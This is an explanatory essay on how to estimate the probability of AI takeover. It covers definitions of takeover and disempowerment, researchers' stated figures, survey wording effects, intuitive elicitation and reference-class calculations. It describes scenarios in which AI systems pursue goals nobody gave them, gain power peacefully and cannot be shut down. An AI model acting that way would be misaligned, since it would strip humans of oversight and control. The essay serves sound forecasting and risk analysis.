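# Estimating the probability of AI takeover: intuition, world models and how to test the number

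## What is being estimated, and why forecasters struggle to give a number

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power over the world and humans have lost that power without choosing to. It need not involve deaths. AI researchers have long disagreed about how likely a takeover is, and they tend to state their views as a single percentage, informally called "P(doom)", for the probability of a disastrous outcome from AI. Some of these percentages are guesses, while others come from step-by-step arguments, comparisons with past events, or computer models of how AI might develop. Researchers usually also discuss transformation speed, which many of them call takeoff speed. This is how quickly AI will go from speeding up human work to far exceeding it and changing the economy, and it determines how much time people would have to notice trouble and react.

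Many of those who try to put a percentage on AI takeover report that they can't, or that their number keeps changing. The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety partly because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He then read up on the subject. He pictures the debate in layers, with newcomers' objections at the bottom, the standard replies above them, then the replies to those replies, and so on. After working through several layers, he was still "far too uncertain" to argue for any position. Knowing which objections have answers doesn't settle how much weight each answer deserves, and those weights are needed to estimate a probability.

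Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who pioneered neural networks, said in a BBC interview in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans seemed "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as Tim Harford recounts in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). His reason, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, is that humanity has never before created beings that may soon be smarter than itself. In the same interview, Hinton thought it "very foolish" to assume that the risk was as low as 1%. A person with no method for choosing between 5% and 30% may still have grounds for rejecting 1%, but that rejection is also an estimate and rests on the same kind of judgement.

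Joe Carlsmith's difficulty is the most instructive because he had a method. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written when he was a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he broke the argument for catastrophe into six steps, put a probability on each and arrived at about 5% by 2070. He admits in a footnote that this estimate moves between roughly 1% and 10%, a tenfold range on the same evidence, depending on his mood and on which considerations are on his mind at the time. By May 2022 he had raised the estimate to more than 10%.

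### Guesses and models

Suppose a traveller has twelve minutes to change trains, and a companion asks how likely they are to make the connection. The traveller says, "About 70%." That number is a credence, a probability that expresses how strongly a person believes something, rather than a measured frequency. It is also an intuitive estimate, meaning one given directly, without stated steps that produce it.

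Now the traveller works it out. The walk between platforms takes five minutes, so the incoming train can be up to seven minutes late and the traveller will still make the connection. Trains on this line are later than that about 30% of the time, and in about half of those cases the second train also leaves late enough to catch. The chance of missing the connection is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the chance of making it is 85%. This is a small world model, an explicit account of what causes what. Anyone can derive a probability from it and check each part. If the companion thinks 85% is too high, they can look up the delay records or time the walk.

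The "half of cases" in that sum is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. It may be much higher than the chance that the second train runs late on an ordinary day, because snow that delays one train tends to delay the other.

The traveller can also estimate the chance from past journeys. If they have attempted this change twenty times and missed it four times, they have an 80% chance of making it. Those twenty journeys form a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for the frequency of their outcomes to guide the estimate. Forecasters call this approach the outside view, and they call reasoning from the details of the case the inside view.

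For trains, we can use the 70%, 85% and 80% estimates to correct one another, and a month of commuting will show which was closest. Forecasters of AI takeover have much less to work with. Paul Christiano co-invented the technique of training AI systems from human feedback, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In lectures given in November 2026 and published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he held that there is no quantitative model for this event and no reference class that would mark it as a 10% event or a 50% event. In his view, any number expresses somebody's subjective opinion. Other researchers have built models and proposed reference classes, and they would dispute so bleak an assessment. But even a perfect model would not help two people who are estimating different things, as people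 in public debate very often are.

### Takeover, disempowerment, extinction, existential catastrophe

Herb Scribner of Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), notes that some speakers use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The same article lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome". These estimates may use different definitions, so the gaps between them don't show how much the three men disagree about what will happen.

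Extinction is the simplest of these events to define, because it means no humans are left. Gowers considers only extinction, and his arithmetic depends on that choice. He reasons that cutting the probability by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, which is a thousandth of the world's population. That figure assumes the event kills everybody, so it would be too high for a takeover that most people survive.

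Christiano's description of takeover comes close to a test. He describes a world in which AI systems are pursuing goals and are in charge on Earth, as humans are today. Anyone who tried to stop them, even a president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after such a transition, but his definition doesn't require those deaths.

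Disempowerment is a broader category, in which humans lose the ability to steer the future by any route, including giving it away. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that works on societal-scale risks from AI, told the L.A. Times for *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people are handing over more and more power as AI automates more of the economy. If each of those decisions is voluntary but together they are irreversible, it is unclear whether humans chose the result. Carlsmith is concerned only with disempowerment that people did not intend. He allows that sharing power with AI systems might be right, provided that humanity does so on purpose and with full knowledge of what it is doing. By that standard, a society that gave up its power gradually, without noticing, did not choose to lose it. A forecaster who pictures takeover as a sudden seizure might well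 leave this case out. Some people would not call it doom at all. *Levels of Doom*, a forum essay on this ambiguity, observes that many people already feel both disempowered and fine.

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Extinction is one kind. A takeover is probably another, but that depends on a judgement about how good the resulting future would be. Carlsmith puts the probability at 95%, leaving 5% for futures in which the AI systems that displaced humans create a good world. So two people could agree on every physical fact about the year 2100 and still disagree about whether an existential catastrophe had occurred.

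The term also has a technical problem. Carlsmith takes his definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, who speaks of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and deliberately leaves open how to measure that potential. If we measure it by the best future still possible, a permanent tyranny might not count as a catastrophe, because the tyrant could always decide to be kind. If we measure it by the expected value of the future, mere bad news counts as a catastrophe. Carlsmith's example is learning that the universe is much smaller than people had thought. The concept is useful for deciding what to care about but poorly suited to scoring forecasts.

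These events overlap but are not the same. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so it can never be the more probable of the two. Takeover can be more or less probable than extinction, because AI systems might take over and leave people alive, or a war fought with AI-designed weapons might kill everyone without any takeover.

### One forecaster, five answers

In 2023 Christiano answered several versions of the question in one sitting, so his answers show how much the choice of event matters in practice. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a blog post, lists his answers and turns them into diagrams. In the list, "powerful AI" means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

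| Version of the question | Christiano's figure in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, from any cause | 20% |
| AI systems take over, including later ones that AI systems build | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

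The figures fit together by addition. To the 15% for systems that humans build, Christiano adds 7% for a takeover further down the line, by smarter AI that the first systems create, and gets 22%. To the 11% for mass death through takeover he adds 9% for mass death by other means, such as a more destructive war, and gets 20%. The 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, that same 9%, and 15% for ruining the future some other way during a period of very fast change, for instance through a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. (There is a small fudge here, which he acknowledged when readers pressed him: the 9% was for most humans dying, and the last sum treats it as though it were extinction.)

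Each of these figures is a fair answer to "what is your P(doom)?", yet the largest is more than four times the smallest. Christiano would sound like an alarmist to someone who saw only the 46% and fairly relaxed to someone who saw only the 11%. More than half of the 46%, 24 points, involves no takeover. He also warned that his estimates drift, so that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. For him at least, that twofold variation from day to day is smaller than the fourfold variation caused by the wording of the question.

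### By when?

Most of Christiano's 2023 figures have no calendar date. Two of them cover the ten years after powerful AI arrives, so they give little information about the risk by any particular year. Carlsmith instead chose 2070, because he wanted a date that he and many of his readers should expect to live to see. He points out that the estimate would be higher with a later date, or if one assumed that sufficiently advanced AI gets built. He put the chance that such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 at 65%, so dividing his 5% estimate by 0.65 gives a risk of about 8% if they do. For a reader who is already sure that such systems are coming, the 8% is the more relevant figure to compare with their own.

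Deadlines can also change when forecasts are repeated. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% "within the next decade". In the same week Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. The L.A. Times quotes both correctly in its article, but in the summary at the top, researchers estimate a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". This combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline and shortens the period from ten years to a little over four. If the risk were spread evenly over Hubinger's ten years, a 10% chance by September 2036 would mean a 4% to 5% chance by the end of 2030.

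A forecaster who estimates the risk over two periods shows how they expect it to change over time. Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, and in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A steady 4% a year would give only 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, over three years, so the second and third years must average nearly 6% each. He expects the annual risk to grow mainly because of how fast AI could advance. He thinks AI could fully automate AI research in anything from several months to several years, and that six months might then bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade. Someone who shared all his views about how AI systems behave, but expected full automation to take twenty years, would put the three-year risk close to zero.

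A three-year figure also differs from a lifetime figure because it excludes later risk. In the November lectures, Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risk within six to twelve months, but he also said that much of the risk lies further out.

### Assuming that people do what?

The September figures are "all things considered", meaning they account for whatever Christiano expects governments and companies to do about the problem. The number that drew attention in November leaves those responses out. Christiano said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He hoped the real probability was much lower, because he did not expect the world to take the fastest path, but he still called the risk with realistic policy responses "exceptionally high".

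September's 15% and November's 50% are not comparable, so they don't show that his estimate more than tripled in two months. The 15% has a three-year limit and assumes a realistic response, while the 50% has no stated date and assumes a reckless one. His figure for the reckless case has been stable. When readers questioned his 2023 list, he suggested about 50% for takeover if nobody made any effort to avoid it, against 22% with realistic efforts. That condition is close to November's, though it concerns effort rather than pace. He does say, though, that he has changed his view of how soon the loss of control could come.

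People drop the conditions on an estimate even more easily than its date. In his introduction to the published lectures, the host Rob Wiblin describes the risk as perhaps as high as 50% without significant additional precautions, then later talks about driving it "down from 50%", as though that were the level today. The event being estimated can change along with the condition. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarised Christiano as giving a one in three chance that, with no slowing down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. That is the probability that AI systems will be able to overthrow the government, which is higher than the probability that they will do it.

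It helps to give the condition its own number, because people who agree on the risk in each scenario can still reach different overall estimates. Suppose two people agree that the chance of takeover is 50% if developers race and 10% if they slow down. One thinks a race has a 30% chance of happening, so her overall figure is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. The other puts the chance of a race at 80% and gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. Their crux, the question whose answer would change an estimate by a large amount, is the political question of whether developers will race, not whether AI systems scheme against their makers.

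The condition is hard to state well. Christiano himself doubted in 2023 that "no policy effort whatsoever" was a clear idea. Companies have commercial reasons to fix bad behavior in their products, and it is hard to say where those fixes end and a policy response begins. "As fast as possible" is similarly unclear because some safety work makes systems more useful and so speeds up progress. It is usually safer to ask first for the all-things-considered figure, and then for a second one under a condition that names particular acts.

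### Posing the question

Harford describes the remedy that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found for vague expert predictions: tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline, and wait. A question about AI takeover needs those elements and an explicit condition as well. Before anyone offers a percentage, the question should settle four things:

1. The event. Is it takeover, any permanent disempowerment, extinction or existential catastrophe? If it is a catastrophe "from AI", does a war that people fight with AI-designed weapons count?
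2. The date. It should be a day in the calendar, or a stated number of years after a milestone that someone could recognise. It should also be plain whether the event must be visible by then, or only past the point of reversal.
3. The conditions. Does the figure include the responses that the forecaster expects from governments and companies, or does it assume a particular course of action?
4. What would count as its having happened. Someone who knew all the facts on the closing date should be able to answer yes or no.

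Take the question "How likely is it that AI ends up taking over?" It names an event of sorts and fails on everything else. A version that meets the list might run:

> What is the probability that, before 1 January 2037, AI systems pursuing goals that people did not knowingly give them will hold power over the world's major decisions, and humans will be unable to take that power back? The estimate should account for the responses you actually expect from governments and companies. The takeover counts as having happened if, by that date, a determined joint attempt by the United States and China to shut those systems down would fail.

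The question depends mainly on the wording about a joint attempt, which is a compromise. Asking whether AI systems command the world's armies would be easier to check. But Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system could gain much of its power peacefully, for example by selling useful goods and services, and he warns that overly precise definitions can exclude scenarios that ought to count. Testing whether people could reverse the situation avoids having to guess how AI systems would gain power. However, the test is hypothetical, since the two governments may never make the attempt.

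Harford also objects that "set a deadline and wait" is not a wholly satisfactory way to score a forecast of everyone's death. The same objection applies to takeover, because afterwards there may be nobody in a position to keep score. For this question, then, the fourth item on the list is less useful for settling bets than for making sure that two forecasters are estimating the probability of the same event.

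The rewritten question can also have a second version that differs only in its second sentence: "Assume that no government delays or forbids the training of any AI system before that date." If a forecaster answers 12% to the first version and 20% to the second, the difference shows roughly how much they expect such interventions to matter. A forecaster who answers 12% to both either expects no government to intervene or thinks intervention would make no difference, and it is worth asking which.

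## Taking a first estimate from intuition, and how far to trust it

A forecaster with a well-posed question can answer it before building any model. Suppose a software engineer who follows AI closely reads the question about a takeover before 1 January 2037 and replies that it "could happen, but probably won't". That reply is consistent with both 5% and 40%. A few exercises can turn it into a number, and any contradictions between her answers help show how far to trust that number.

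### Getting a number out of a feeling

She can begin by imagining an urn of 100 balls, some of them red, and drawing one without looking. She then compares the chance that it is red with the chance of a takeover by 2037. She thinks the takeover is more likely if the urn has one red ball, but less likely if it has 50. The takeover still seems slightly more likely at 10 red balls and less likely at 20. At 15 she can't choose, so her estimate is about 15%. Forecasters often set this up as a choice between two bets with the same prize. That works badly for takeover because money may be worthless to her after one, so she might prefer to bet on the urn even if she thought the takeover more likely.

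Where she starts can affect where she stops, an effect called anchoring. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) illustrates it with the price of German cars. If researchers first ask some people whether the average price is above or below $100,000, and ask others the same about $30,000, the two groups' estimates can differ by as much as $35,000, half the distance between the anchors. People confidently deny that the first question influenced them. So the engineer should go through the urn twice, once upwards from one red ball and once downwards from 99. If she stops at 8 the first time and at 25 the second, her feeling doesn't distinguish between the values in that range. Other people's figures are anchors too, so she should write down her own estimate before looking up Hinton's 10% or Christiano's 50%.

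Next she gives the same estimate as odds. A probability of 15% is 3 to 17, or roughly 1 in 7. The change of format matters most to people who think the risk is tiny, because there are no whole percentages between 0% and 1%. Someone who answers "1%" and then "1 in 50,000" has given estimates that differ by a factor of 500, and was probably using "1%" to mean "very unlikely". Coin flips make small probabilities easier to picture. The chance of ten heads in a row is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of twenty is about 1 in a million, so a person who puts takeover at one in a million should be as surprised by it as by twenty heads in a row.

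The engineer can also estimate the opposite outcome, without looking back at her first answer. This has to be the exact negation, not "AI goes well", because many futures involve neither a takeover nor a good result. If she puts the chance of no takeover by 2037 at 95%, her two probabilities add up to 110%. The total probably exceeds 100% because she thought of ways for AI systems to escape control when answering the first question, and of safeguards when answering the second. Dividing both figures by 1.1 would make them add up to 100% but hide the conflict. She would learn more by adapting Klein's "premortem", in which a project team imagines that its plan has failed and spends two minutes writing down why. She imagines that it is 2037 and the takeover has happened, and lists the reasons. Then she does the same for a 2037 without a takeover, reads both lists and answers again.

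Finally, she repeats the exercise after a week. If her answer has moved from 15% to 6% and she has learned nothing relevant in between, the difference is noise. Carlsmith and Christiano both report this kind of drift. Kahneman and Klein consider inconsistency a major weakness of informal judgement, and cite a 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, and applied those weights mechanically to new patients. The formula almost always did better than the clinician it was based on. It used no knowledge that the clinician lacked, so its advantage must have come from treating every case the same way. The engineer can remove some of the noise by averaging several of her own answers, but this won't remove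 an error that all of them share.

Passing these checks is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. A person can say week after week that the chance of takeover is 15%, or 1 in 7, and that the chance of no takeover is 85%, and still be badly wrong.

### How wording moves the answers

Groups of experts contradict themselves in similar ways. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results of the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. (AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described those results as coming soon.) Everyone in the 2023 survey answered a general question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task. Each respondent was also randomly given one of three versions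 of a question about extinction.

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming such AI exists | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 51% |

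The last row describes a narrower event than the second. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity, so its probability can't be higher, yet its median estimate is twice as high. The doubling exaggerates the difference because researchers tend to answer in round numbers. When the share answering at least 10% rises from 47% to 51%, the median jumps from 5% to 10%. With 1,321 and 661 people answering the two versions, chance alone could produce a gap of four points. But the same doubling occurred in the 2022 survey, so chance probably doesn't fully explain it. Perhaps the words "inability to control" make it easier for respondents to picture how the outcome could happen.

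Wording has a much larger effect on forecasts of timing. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so one would expect similar dates. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the 69-year gap, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

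Answers also depend on whether people supply the year or the probability. Half of the respondents gave years for set probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and the other half gave probabilities for set years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. The engineer can check herself for this effect by naming the year by which she would put the risk of takeover at 15%. If she says 2050, she has contradicted her answer for 2037.

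In the most extreme case, changing the format of the question changed the answers by a factor of nearly a million. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament on existential risks in 2022, also surveyed college graduates. Asked for a percentage, the median graduate put human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 5%. In a follow-up, the researchers gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. Grace and colleagues also cite a drop by a factor of nearly a million for the risk from AI.

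If AI researchers' answers are equally fragile, their 5% might stand for a minuscule probability. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) argues against this reading. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, so it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5. However, people do overestimate small percentages. In survey data that Navarro analyses in *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025), the median respondent thought that 19% of people had a household income over $500,000, when the true figure was about 1%. Those respondents were members of the public guessing at an unfamiliar quantity, so the comparison with AI researchers is loose. AI Impacts' better argument is that researchers who had already thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher figures, although they were the most likely to have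 compared the risk with other rare events.

Nobody yet knows which format brings people closer to the truth. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader proposed separating the two by giving one group rare events in percentages and another group common events, such as rolling a five, as "1 in 6". An employee of the institute liked the idea and said the size of the effect had surprised the team. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the organisers later listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities among their topics for future research.

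Sometimes the error is in how an answer is interpreted. In 2025 the same institute asked a panel of experts what share of panelists would say, in 2030, that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who was certain that progress would be slow, and expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid anyway, would have given the same answer. After readers objected, the institute reworded its report to match the question, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement.

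### When a hunch deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein wrote their paper expecting to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually consider a single course of action and usually choose well. As a young psychologist, Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. He still felt sure after feedback from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless.

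They concluded that both experiences were typical of their settings. Skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something the expert has stored in memory. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Fires and sick infants meet both conditions, but share prices and long-term political events, which Kahneman and Klein treat as close to unpredictable, meet neither. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

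The run-up to an AI takeover may be partly regular in this sense. Researchers can train many AI systems and repeatedly observe which methods produce systems that cheat on their tasks. If the outcome depends mostly on such facts, reliable cues could exist. But it also depends on how governments and rival companies respond, and predicting that looks much more like the long-term political forecasting that Kahneman and Klein consider hopeless. People who regard takeover as mainly an engineering problem will be more optimistic that this condition holds than people who regard it as mainly political.

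Takeover fails the other condition on either view, because nobody has seen one and so nobody has learned from experience to recognise its early signs. Ten years without a takeover wouldn't refute an estimate of 15%. Forecasters get feedback on nearer questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, for example, compares a survey's predictions for that year with what happened. A forecaster who does well there has some claim to good intuitions about the pace of AI, but the skill may not extend to what very capable systems will do with power. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise", as when weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

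Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true. Warnings about AI could have the opposite effect. If they lead developers to take precautions and no takeover follows, they will look like false alarms.

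The engineer's 15% may still be right, but the strength of her feeling is no reason to believe it. Confidence often reflects how consistent a person's information is, even when it is flimsy and repetitive. Someone who has read twenty essays built on the same argument may feel very sure of 90%, and someone whose colleagues all find the idea silly may feel equally sure of 0.1%. Both may also have answered an easier question without noticing, such as how vividly they can picture a takeover or how much they trust the people who run AI companies.

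### Judgement against simple rules

If intuition is unreliable, a formula might do better. Psychologists have compared the two since the 1950s, and *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives an example. Teachers in the University of Oregon's psychology department rated 111 of their graduate students on a five-point scale. The admissions committee's original scores for these students had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Dawes also tried a formula that put each student's entrance-exam score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity on a common scale and added them with equal weights. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.48.

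This comparison alone is weaker evidence than it looks. The committee's correlation of 0.19 comes from only 23 of the students, so it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.56. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) provides stronger evidence. It pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were, on average, about 10% more accurate than clinicians. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formulas did better in 63 of the studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

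Dawes attributes the pattern to people being good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated each case's overall severity. Their severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients survived, but a formula based on the features they had coded did predict survival.

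These results apply only partly to AI takeover, because the outcomes in all of those comparisons were known. The researchers could fit a rule to past students or patients, or at least check it against them. Kahneman and Klein say an algorithm needs, among other things, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that won't soon make it obsolete, and an estimate of AI takeover has none of these three.

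Dawes did recommend equal weights even where nobody can measure the outcome, such as an applicant's eventual "professional self-actualization". To use them, a forecaster needs only a list of relevant factors and whether each one raises or lowers the risk. With AI, people disagree even about that. Letting anyone download a powerful model might increase the risk by spreading dangerous systems, or reduce it by keeping power from concentrating in a few companies. An admissions committee can use total scores to rank applicants, but without past outcomes nobody can convert a score into a probability. A forecaster could still apply the same checklist every six months to judge whether the danger is growing, and would gain from the consistency that made Goldberg's formulas better than his clinicians.

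### What intuition can add

An expert's hunch may contain evidence that the expert can't yet put into words. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings.

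The same questioning could work on an AI researcher whose estimate of takeover has risen for no reason they can name. Asking "why 30%?" will probably produce a stock argument, so it may be more useful to ask what they were working on when their estimate last changed, what the system did, and what they had expected it to do. If the answer is an odd behaviour that turned up in several unrelated experiments, other people can look for it too. The big difference from the hospital is that a blood test soon showed whether the nurse was right about the infant, while the researcher's estimate has no such quick check.

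We also can't avoid intuition entirely. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts points out that a government choosing between rushing a technology and regulating it is already relying on a guess about benefits and harms. It adds that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. Explicit models depend on guesses too. Carlsmith split his argument into six steps, but he still had to judge the probability of each.

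But a smaller question can be easier to judge well. The engineer has never seen an AI takeover, but she may have seen several companies find a fault in an AI system shortly before its release, and learned within weeks whether they delayed. If a model of takeover needs the probability of such a delay, she can use the urn to estimate that too, and she will have had some practice at judging similar cases.

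## Estimating from comparable past events

The engineer can also count past cases, which gives her a number that doesn't change with her mood. When Tetlock tested political experts' forecasts of leadership changes, policy shifts and economic indicators, the experts had trouble beating a simple extrapolation from base rates (how often such things had happened before). Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues restate that finding in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

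A forecaster using this method chooses some reference classes and counts the cases and the disasters in each. She turns each count into a probability for the period in her question. Then she averages the probabilities, giving more weight to the classes that most resemble AI.

### A count by hand

Suppose she starts with inventions that people might reasonably have feared would destroy humanity. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff searched a list of historic inventions for these in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), and his figures imply nine distinct kinds. None of the nine wiped people out or took power from them, so the raw frequency is 0 in 9, but she can't conclude from this that a tenth would be perfectly safe.

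Laplace's rule of succession deals with this problem. After *s* disasters in *n* cases, it puts the probability of disaster in the next case at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The formula follows from assuming, before looking at any cases, that every underlying frequency between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In effect, the rule adds two imaginary cases, one disastrous and one safe. With no disasters in nine cases, it gives 1/11, or about 9%.

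Nine cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if 40% of such inventions ended in disaster, there would be about a 1% chance (0.6⁹) of nine safe ones in a row. The estimate also depends on which imaginary cases are added to the count. Freitas-Groff adds half a disaster and half a safe case, which statisticians call a Jeffreys prior, and gets 0.5/10, or 5%. He also tried counting individual inventions instead of kinds, about 81 in all, which lowers his estimate to 0.6% and Laplace's to 1.2%. For extinction, the count of past disasters has to be zero however dangerous inventions are, because people can only do the counting if humanity has survived.

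She next uses great ape species as the comparison. Of the eight living species, only humans gained power over the rest. Laplace's rule gives a probability of (1 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 20%.

Both estimates assume that the newcomer has arrived. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that AI far more capable than people will exist early enough to take over before 2037, she should multiply by 0.7. That leaves about 6% from inventions and 14% from apes. (The 70% is an intuitive estimate, so she hasn't escaped intuition.)

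Other reference classes give a rate per year. If the yearly probability is *f*, the probability of at least one event in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which becomes 63.4% over a century. People who add the yearly risks instead get 100%, and those who average them get 1%. The formula assumes that the years are independent and equally risky. Christiano's AI forecasts of 4% for one year and 15% for three do not fit the assumption of equal risk.

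AI research has gone on for 70 years, since a workshop in 1956, without a takeover. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a 1/72 chance of a takeover in the next year, which compounds to 13% over ten years. Strictly, the yearly chance should fall after each further year without a takeover. The chance of ten years without one is then 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81, so the ten-year risk is about 12%.

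But no AI system could have taken over in 1960. If she starts counting at the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, she has only four years without a takeover, and the same multiplication gives a 5/15 chance of ten more, so the risk rises to 67%. Neither period had a takeover, so the difference comes almost entirely from the assumption built into the rule, which four years of data are too few to outweigh.

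She finds the apes most relevant and gives them a weight of 50%, with 30% for inventions and 20% for the 70-year count. Her combined estimate is 0.5 × 14% + 0.3 × 6.4% + 0.2 × 12.3%, or about 11%. That is close to the 15% she got from the urn, but it rises to 22% if she uses the four-year count instead of the 70-year one.

### Six classes for superhuman AI

Freitas-Groff did this on a much larger scale. He asked how likely superhuman AI was to cause human extinction by 2070, and what share it would control of the resources otherwise available to humans. The table gives his averages for the first fifty years after such AI appears.

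| Reference class | What he counted, for example | Extinction | Share controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Large animals that died out after humans arrived; land that humans use | 6.7% (0.5%) | 6.0% (0.01%) |
| Other alleged extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovae, engineered pandemics | 0.005% (0.0004%) | – |
| Governments and companies | Public spending as a share of GDP; company assets | – | 20% (29%) |
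| Earlier inventions | Threatening inventions that killed everyone; major ones that transformed the world | 3.9% (2.8%) | 14% (9%) |
| AI systems so far | Recorded AI incidents; work that machines could automate | 0.07% (0.14%) | 31% (56%) |
| Product defects | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% (0.06%) | – |
| All classes together | | 3.8% (0.03%) | 16% (26%) |

The first figure in each cell is a weighted arithmetic mean, and the figure in brackets is a weighted geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude. For 10% and 1 in 10,000, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is about 0.3%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaced zeros with the next smallest value in the class (winsorising).

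He weighted measures equally by default, gave less weight to those that largely duplicated each other, and made exceptions for any he found especially convincing. Among the classes, he gave the most weight to species, then to other extinction threats, and far less to the rest.

In the species class, the same extinctions give very different estimates depending on which species are grouped with humans. About half of the species of large animals died out shortly after humans reached them, which suggests a 50% risk. But Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven great apes, so the average for a great ape is an eighth of that, or 6%. If every primate counts as a highly intelligent species, he divides by 450 instead and gets 0.1%.

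He also had to adjust for the difference in speed between prehistoric humans and AI. Humans exterminated almost nothing in their first fifty years, but AI may act faster. So he gave half the weight to calendar time and half to computing time, assuming that AI could perform as many computations in fifty years as all of humanity had performed by the time those animals died out.

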